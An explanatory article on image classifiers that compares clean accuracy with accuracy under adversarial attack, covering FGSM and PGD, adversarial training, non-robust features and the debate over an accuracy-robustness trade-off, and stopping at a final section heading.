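# Clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and what t-SNE maps of a network's features add

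## What clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and learned features are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a long list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple calculations. A training procedure uses labelled pictures to adjust the constants in these calculations, called weights. Developers then try the network on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of the test set that the network labels correctly.

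Clean accuracy is a good predictor of how the network will do on more pictures of the same kind, but a poor one of how it will do when someone alters the pictures to cause mistakes. Researchers measure performance on altered pictures separately, as accuracy under attack or robust accuracy. When the two accuracies differ, many researchers also examine the network's features, which are the intermediate numbers it computes before producing a label.

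Much of the research uses a few standard image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothes in the same format. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes.

### An average and a worst case

Behind any test set stands a data distribution $D$, which fixes how probable each pair of a picture $x$ and its correct label $y$ is. The clean accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the probability of a correct answer on a random draw:

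$$A_{\text{clean}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x) = y\,]$$

Accuracy on the test set estimates this average. With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy near 95%, the estimate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, so sampling error rarely matters here.

Robust accuracy puts a worst case inside the average. Let δ be a change to the picture, one number per input value, and let ε be the largest size of change that the attacker may make. Then

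$$A_{\varepsilon}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\,]$$

The permitted versions of a picture form a ball of radius ε around it, and the picture counts as an error under attack if the network misclassifies any version in that ball. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in terms of errors, as standard risk and robust risk.

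The ball includes the unaltered picture, because δ = 0 is a permitted change. A picture that counts as robust is therefore one that the classifier already gets right, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. No inequality holds in the other direction. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

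$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of clean pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right that lies within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. Clean accuracy determines only the natural error. The boundary error can be anywhere from zero to the clean accuracy, depending on how close the boundary is to the data.

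Zhang and colleagues also give an artificial case with 0% natural error and 100% robust error, but the correct label there flips back and forth within ε, so the attacker changes the input's true class. Trained networks come close to this extreme even when the correct label stays the same. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network to 91.61% clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, but under attack it classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly. A more modern architecture does not help by itself. An image transformer in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) had 97.88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and fell to near zero under most attacks.

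### How large a change the attacker may make

The formula needs a measure of the size of δ, usually the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every value at once by up to ε each. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

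Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The most common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, so every red, green and blue value may move by up to eight of its 255 steps, a change people hardly notice. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the attacker moves all of them by the full 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to move every value by only about 2.3 steps, or a single value by half its range.

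These perturbation budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, uses 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. These thresholds come from earlier work and are small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout the ball. A robust accuracy means very little without its norm and budget. Even a high one doesn't show that a model withstands rotations, colour changes or other alterations outside the ball.

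### The discovery, and the arithmetic of many small changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 length, that would make the network output that label and keep all pixel values in the valid range. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that worked and was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, a well-known ImageNet network labelled every altered image "ostrich".

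Random noise of similar size did far less damage. One of their small MNIST networks had a test error of 1.64%. Changes chosen to cause errors, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the same images, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. The images that cause errors are thus close to ordinary images but rare, so average accuracy on ordinary images can miss them. Networks with a different design, or trained on entirely different images, also misclassified a relatively large fraction of the altered images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

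A linear classifier is enough to show how harmless-looking changes add up. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and answers according to the sign of the total:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Suppose an attacker wants to raise this score and may move each value by at most ε. The best move is to raise each value by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative. Every value then adds ε times the absolute size of its weight, and the total shift is

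$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) = \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose a linear classifier takes a CIFAR-10-size input of 3,072 values, and every weight has an absolute size of 0.02. The absolute weights then add up to 61.4. With ε = 8/255, changing one value shifts the score by only about 0.0006, but changing all of them in the harmful direction shifts it by 61.4 × 0.031, or about 1.93. An image with a score of +1 ends up at −0.93 and is misclassified. Changing each value by 5/255 would have been enough, since the exact distance to the boundary is 1/61.4, or about 0.016. If the attacker instead picks each direction at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.035, some 55 times smaller. The damage comes from the number of inputs, since a classifier with ten inputs and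 the same weights would shift by only 0.006 even under the best attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the effect shown by this calculation is also the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks. In their view, designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train, so the networks share the weakness of linear models. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They tested the calculation on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. That budget is less severe than it sounds, because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the digits.

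### One-step and iterative attacks

A neural network has no single list of weights from pixels to score, but it has a local substitute. Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image states, for each input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the gradient as if it were the weight list of a linear model and took one step of full size:

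$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ is the network's weights and $L$ is the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient computation. It finds the worst change in the ball for a linear model, but for a network it does so only to the extent that the network behaves linearly across the whole step.

Often it does not, and an attacker does better with many short steps, checking the direction each time. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, became the standard form of this idea after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

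1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2, commonly 20 times or more.

In symbols, with Π for the return to the permitted set in step 4:

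$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small MNIST classifier on which the two attacks differ clearly. They ran both attacks at a range of ℓ∞ budgets, with 20 steps of 0.01 for PGD.

| Budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 0.05 | 95.0 | 93.9 |
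| 0.10 | 84.6 | 75.1 |
| 0.15 | 60.2 | 32.5 |
| 0.20 | 27.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

At a budget of 0.15, this network is nearly twice as accurate under FGSM as under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would overstate its robustness. Even the PGD result overstates it at the largest budget, because 20 steps of 0.01 cannot move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other.

Any published robust accuracy that rests on attacks is an upper bound on the true one. An attack that finds a harmful change proves that the image is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. Computing the true figure exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Mathematical certificates can guarantee that no harmful change exists around a given image, but they often understate robustness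 badly. Most researchers therefore rely on strong attacks, especially AutoAttack, a fixed set of four. The result still depends on which attack they choose. One ImageNet model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) kept 48.4% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

Mądry and colleagues still had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from the networks they examined and doesn't show whether PGD is reliable against a defence that makes the gradients uninformative.

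### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done the worst it can:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximization and the outer minimization. For each batch of training images, PGD approximates the inner maximum by attacking the current network. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and PGD attacks the updated network using the next batch.

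The effect of adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network can learn to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD, so they trained with PGD instead. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% clean accuracy for a wide network trained in the ordinary way. Nine years later the gap has narrowed but not closed. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

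The protection is also specific to the size of the changes used in training. Durgule trained one Fashion-MNIST network against changes of up to 0.1 and another against changes of up to 0.2. The two had similar clean accuracy (86.0% and 84.4%) and similar accuracy under PGD at 0.1 (73.0% and 75.3%). Under PGD at 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 dropped to 8.4%, while the one trained at 0.2 kept 68.2%. The clean accuracies and the accuracies at 0.1 gave no reason to expect this gap of about 60 points.

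Researchers still disagree about why ordinary training leaves networks so vulnerable to attack. The linear explanation holds for linear models, but measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) count against extending it to deep ones. Between an image and its FGSM version, a deep network passes through many different linear pieces, whereas the linear explanation assumes roughly one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and suspect that networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere. According to a follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training drops features that are predictive but fragile, and fewer features need less packing. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The images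 that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class, so almost any picture is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

### What happens between the pixels and the label

A deep network is a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last layer produces one score per class. The list at a given layer is called the network's features, or its representation of the image, at that layer.

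Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly excite a single unit with the images that most strongly excite a random mixture of units, and found both groups about equally easy to interpret. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. Researchers therefore tend to treat the full list of numbers as the coordinates of one point, rather than read each number separately, and to ask which images have points near each other.

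Researchers usually inspect the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, write its output as $R(x)$ and note that the rest of the network is only a linear classifier acting on $R(x)$. An attack that changes the predicted class has therefore moved $R(x)$ across a flat boundary between two classes, however the earlier layers processed the image. The training loss pushes this layer towards features that such boundaries can separate, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) explains, so clean images tend to cluster by class. To see how early the separation begins, researchers can train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the features of any earlier layer.

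*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example of a small network that describes each picture of a cat or a car by 16 features. When these features are drawn in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, they form one mixed cloud before training and two clumps after it. The share of points whose nearest neighbour has the same label changes less than the pictures do, from about 62% before training to 78% after.

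Researchers draw the same kind of map for attacked images because robust accuracy only counts failures and doesn't describe what happened inside the network. The features of an attacked cat image might land in the middle of the dog features, just across the boundary, or in a region where no ordinary image's features fall, and each case would count as one error. A map might also show whether the features start to shift in the early layers or only near the end.

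In an undefended network, features deep within the dog cluster are good evidence that the last layer will label the image a dog, but weak evidence that the image contains anything resembling one. Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated images and altered the first until its penultimate-layer features nearly matched those of the second. With an undefended network, the altered image still looked almost exactly like the original. With an adversarially trained network, they could not bring the features close until they allowed changes much larger than those used in training, and the altered image then looked like the second image.

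## A toy problem where the more accurate classifier is the less robust one

The features that separate the classes in an undefended network can be easy to alter. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example, a problem small enough to solve exactly, in which the most accurate classifier possible is almost always wrong under attack.

### One strong clue and 10,000 weak ones

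The task has two classes, +1 and −1, which are equally common. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers. The first number equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Each of the others comes from a normal distribution whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

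Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and η = 0.03. A classifier that copies the first number is right 95% of the time. The sign of any single weak number matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the noise in the weak numbers is independent, so most of it cancels in their average, which has mean 0.03y and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The average has the wrong sign only when noise shifts it more than three standard deviations toward zero, so a classifier that uses this sign has 99.87% clean accuracy.

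An attacker can now change every number by up to ε = 0.06. This is too little to flip the sign of the first number, which is always +1 or −1, and small compared with the weak numbers' natural spread of 1. The attacker subtracts 0.06y from each weak number, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average is now centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%.

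| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | 95 | 95 |
| Average of the weak numbers | 99.87 | 0.13 |
| Best possible weighting of both | 99.95 | under 1 |

The classifier in the last row weighs all the evidence by Bayes' rule, so no classifier can be more accurate on clean inputs, however much training data it has. It is still almost useless under attack.

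### Why no accurate classifier escapes

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier for this task has the same weakness. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% accuracy under attack, one with 99% at most 19%, and one with 99.87% at most about 2.6%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first number reaches it, so the bound cannot be lowered there.

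The proof needs only one attacker, who subtracts 2ηy from every weak number. The weak numbers then have exactly the distribution that they have in clean inputs of the other class. Say that they "point to" a class when they follow that class's distribution, and define two rates for any classifier, averaged over the two classes:

- $u$ is how often it goes against both clues when the first number and the weak numbers point to the same class.
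- $v$ is how often it sides with the first number when the two clues conflict.

In clean inputs the weak numbers always point to the right class, and the first number agrees with probability $p$. The classifier therefore errs at the rate

$$\text{clean error} = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

Under attack the weak numbers always point to the wrong class. The first number is still right with probability $p$, but now these inputs are the conflicts, and the classifier gets them right only by siding with it. In the remaining inputs both clues are wrong, and only going against both gives the right answer:

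$$\text{accuracy under attack} = p\,v + (1-p)\,u$$

Multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $p\,v + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,u$, which is at least as large as the accuracy under attack because $p \ge 0.5$. Since the clean error is at most $\delta$, the accuracy under attack is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. Conflicts make up 5% of clean inputs, and a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak numbers there. But conflicts make up 95% of attacked inputs, where following the weak numbers gives the wrong answer.

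The classifier that training produces depends on the measure it optimizes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak numbers are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 for this $d$), a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, gets above 99% accuracy on clean data and below 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak numbers no weight and reaches accuracy $p$ both on clean data and under attack, so comparing the two by clean accuracy alone would favor the support vector machine.

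Their experiments on real images showed a similar pattern. A CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way had 92.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowered this to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. The decline fits the toy model but could have other causes.

### Non-robust features in real images

The toy model is relevant to photographs only if photographs contain something like the weak numbers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do, and called such patterns non-robust features. "Feature" has a wider meaning here than the output of a network's layer. It is any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from an image, shifted so that its average is zero. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if it agrees with the label on average, and an attacker can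 reverse this agreement within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Each weak number in the toy problem scores 0.03 on the first measure and −0.03 on the second. The strong number scores 0.90 and 0.84, so it is robust.

Nobody can list the non-robust features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for them indirectly:

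1. Train an ordinary classifier on the training images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random and make a small change that leads the classifier to output that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person it now looks mislabelled: a picture of a dog, say, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

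Because the targets are random, what a person sees in a picture gives almost no information about its label, and only the small changes connect the two. If those changes exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new network would learn nothing useful for classifying unaltered photographs and would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

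One objection is that the small changes might contain a faint trace of what the target class looks like. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy, but they also ran a version of the experiment whose result is harder to explain this way. They assigned each original class a target by a fixed rule instead of at random, so the visible content predicted the new labels well but was consistently wrong for the test set. A network that relied on visible content would do badly on that test, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

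The result has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. The second figure is ten points below the original but still more than three times chance.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random version on five sets of medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. But the non-robust features were less useful on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. An ordinary PathMNIST network had 88.6% accuracy on clean images and an adversarially trained one had 76.1%, while on corrupted images the ordinary network had 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%.

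These experiments establish that non-robust features exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that every adversarial example exploits such features, which Ilyas and colleagues did not claim. Crawford and colleagues looked for exceptions by testing each successful adversarial example on four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If the change had altered a real pattern in the data, it should affect these networks too. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples barely affected the other four networks, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues call these exceptions adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular network, and conclude that attacks mostly exploit non-robust features once the budget is large enough.

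Researchers also dispute how general these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in any deep sense. According to the summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), it argues that they help networks that learn from labels but not networks trained in other ways. *Natural Jammers* also reports unaltered test images on which non-robust features mislead ordinary networks and robust networks do better. Neither finding undermines the link to clean accuracy, because any pattern that predicts the labels of a standard benchmark's test set can raise a network's score.

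### Accuracy gained from pixels that carry no information

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced a fragile network by adding pixels that, unlike non-robust features, contain no information about the class. They enlarged each CIFAR-10 image by placing rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the original ones. In the main experiment the image grew fivefold in each direction, so only one pixel in 25 came from the photograph. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the enlarged images, and its clean accuracy was 95.63%, up from 90.47% on the original ones. They think accuracy rose because the constants make many otherwise interchangeable settings of the weights distinct, which makes a good setting easier to find.

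Bai and colleagues then attacked the enlarged images at 8/255 and let the attacker change the inserted pixels too. Most of the harmful change was in those pixels. The inserted pixels never vary during training, so training doesn't penalize the network for responding strongly to changes in them, and the loss rises steeply in those directions. As a check, they used a mask to reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack and before classification.

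| CIFAR-10 images | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Basic iterative method, 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.47 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| With inserted pixels | 95.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With inserted pixels, reset by the mask | 95.63 | 88.11 | 86.25 | 60.02 |

The experiment supports only the claim that changing the input format can raise clean accuracy by five points while creating new directions for an attack, which clean accuracy doesn't measure. The table doesn't support Bai and colleagues' interpretation that the network traded robustness for accuracy, because the original network had almost no robustness to lose, and a fall from 0.01% to 0.00% is meaningless.

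The recovery to 86.25% doesn't measure robustness either, because the attacker did not know about the mask and wasted most of the budget on pixels that the mask would reset. The basic iterative method, a simple relative of PGD, left accuracy at only 60.02%, so the true figure can't be higher than that, and an attacker who took the mask into account would probably reduce it much further. The recovery also depends on the layout. When Bai and colleagues enlarged the images twofold instead of fivefold, clean accuracy was still 95.13%, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.00% even with the mask, because changes to the original pixels were enough to fool that network.

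### The case against an inherent trade-off

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is correct, but it concerns a distribution they chose. Its classes overlap, and the attacker's budget of 2η is as large as the distance between the two class means on each weak number, so the attack turns the weak numbers into real evidence for the wrong class. A change of 8/255 to a photograph of a dog doesn't seem to create real evidence for another class.

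Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this doubt on four datasets. For every training image, they found the nearest image of a different class by ℓ∞ distance. In CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In MNIST it was 0.737, against a budget of 0.1. The margin was narrowest in Street View House Numbers, a set of photographed digits, where the smallest distance was 0.094, about three times the budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger in every dataset.

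If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. It measures the distance from the input to the closest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. A change smaller than $r$ leaves the input within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other. For CIFAR-10, $r$ could be 0.106, more than three times the standard limit on perturbation size.

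This is a strong argument that nothing in these datasets forces a choice between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in it. First, they measured distances only between images in the datasets, so the full distribution could contain closer pairs, though these must be rare. Second, constructing the ideal classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, so the proof doesn't show how to train it.

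Adversarial training may lower accuracy because of poor generalization. Yang and colleagues found that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 93% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on its training images but only 43.5% on test images, so it could fit robust answers but failed to generalize them. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a method from Zhang and colleagues that penalizes changes in the network's output under attack, accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy barely changed.

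Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the tradeoff to limited data and show that extra examples can increase error even when their labels are correct. Suppose the true rule multiplies three input values by 1, 0 and 1 and adds the results. One training example, (0, 0, 1), determines only the third weight, and a method that prefers small weights sets the other two to 0. Adding the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0) forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest solution sets both to ½. The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the second input value has more than three times the variance of the first, the average error on ordinary inputs goes up. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine all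 three weights.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. They then added 500,000 unlabelled images, labelled them with an ordinary network, and trained adversarially on everything, a method called robust self-training. Clean accuracy reached 91.8% and accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255 reached 58.5%, which is 4.5 and 12.7 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. Since both improved, the trade-off between them is not fixed. More data does not always help, however. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small samples of MNIST and reduced it on large ones. The two findings are compatible if the loss in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and later shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues note this pattern in parallel theoretical work on small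 perturbation budgets.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from the training objective. Adversarial training pushes a network to output the same class probabilities everywhere in the ball around an image. The label should stay the same there, but the true probabilities may change. Suppose one image is a cat with probability 0.9 and a slightly blurrier neighbour is a cat with probability 0.7. The usual objective penalizes a network that outputs both probabilities correctly, and even a model with the true probabilities would not minimize it. They propose comparing the network's output at each altered image with the true probabilities for that altered image.

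Those probabilities are unknown for real photographs, so they replaced the usual loss with squared error, which their theory connects to the new objective. One large CIFAR-10 network reached 88.1% clean accuracy and 61.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 86.0% and 60.7% for the earlier method they built on. They say a trade-off remains in practice when data is limited.

These three lines of work make it unlikely that the toy theorem's trade-off is unavoidable for natural images at the usual perturbation budgets. Raghunathan and colleagues add that people show a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since the changes are designed to be too small for people to notice. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this point, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people are insensitive to. A robust classifier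 might have to give up the accuracy gained from those patterns.

Nobody has yet trained the ideal classifier that Yang and colleagues describe. Even with the extra images, the robust network of Raghunathan and colleagues had clean accuracy 3.4 points below that of an ordinary one, and *VanillaBench* finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy across published models even after matching their architectures. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off one of the most important flaws of adversarial training, cites theoretical work that questions whether it is inherent, and tries to raise clean and robust accuracy together.

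### Clean accuracy without any conflict

Clean accuracy can be uninformative about robustness even if the two never conflict. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) treats them as separate objectives that need not be opposed. If the first number in the toy problem always equals the label ($p = 1$), the theorem no longer sets any limit, and the classifier that copies the first number scores 100% both on clean inputs and under attack. The average of the 10,000 weak numbers still scores 99.87% on clean inputs and 0.13% under attack. With 40,000 weak numbers, the average would make about one clean error in a billion, so the two classifiers' clean accuracies would be indistinguishable on any realistic test set.

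Nothing in ordinary training favors the robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss leads to an accurate one that is not robust. CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. Its classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, yet ordinary training produces accurate networks that fail under attack.

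## Clean and attacked accuracy compared across hundreds of image classifiers

An accurate classifier is not necessarily robust, but if clean accuracy and robustness were correlated in either direction among the models people build, a developer could learn something about a model's robustness without running an attack. Large comparisons of published models differ even on the direction of the relationship, mostly because they compare different groups of models.

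### Eighteen undefended ImageNet models

Su, Zhang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). They tested 18 well-known, undefended ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012), with 56.9% clean accuracy, to NASNet (2017), with 82.7%. They drew 1,000 validation images at random and attacked each model on the ones it classified correctly. Their attacks included FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM that resembles PGD, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a successful change with a small ℓ2 length. In the main tests, the attacker had to make the model output a specific wrong class, picked at random.

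The iterative and Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded nearly every time on every model, so success rates could not rank the models. Su and colleagues ranked them by distortion instead, the average size of the smallest successful change that the attack found. For the ℓ∞ norm they fitted this relation between distortion and the error rate on clean images:

$$\text{distortion} \approx 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1 - A_{\text{clean}})$$

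Halving the error rate lowers the fitted distortion by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02. The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate model, so fooling NASNet takes changes only about a third as large.

Distortion depends on how good the attack is, so they also computed CLEVER, a score that requires no attack. It estimates how steeply the network's outputs can change near an image and uses this to estimate a distance within which the label should stay the same. On 100 of the images, this score also fell along with the logarithm of the error, though less sharply, with a fitted value for NASNet about half that for AlexNet. The distortions showed the same pattern on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, so the pattern does not come from testing the accurate models on harder images.

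These fits overstate the case for a trade-off, however, because they use only the six of the 18 models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other model beats on both accuracy and robustness. If one frontier model is more accurate than another, it must also be less robust, so the choice of models guaranteed a downward slope. Only the slope's logarithmic shape is a finding. The twelve models left out include MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones. Its clean accuracy of 59.1% is close to AlexNet's, but it was among the most vulnerable of the 18 models, while AlexNet was the most robust.

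The line can't continue much further either. It reaches zero distortion at about 88% clean accuracy, and *VanillaBench* lists a 2022 ImageNet model with 91.0%.

Architecture family affected robustness more than size did. Models of one family had similar robustness at different depths. Most adversarial examples fooled mainly members of the family they were made for, but those made for the VGG family fooled all the other models well. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks needed slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to be fooled and were generally more accurate. The 152-layer ResNet, for example, had 77.8% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for the 50-layer one. Accuracy and robustness therefore rose together slightly within these families, although along the frontier across families, robustness falls as accuracy rises.

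### What defended models give up

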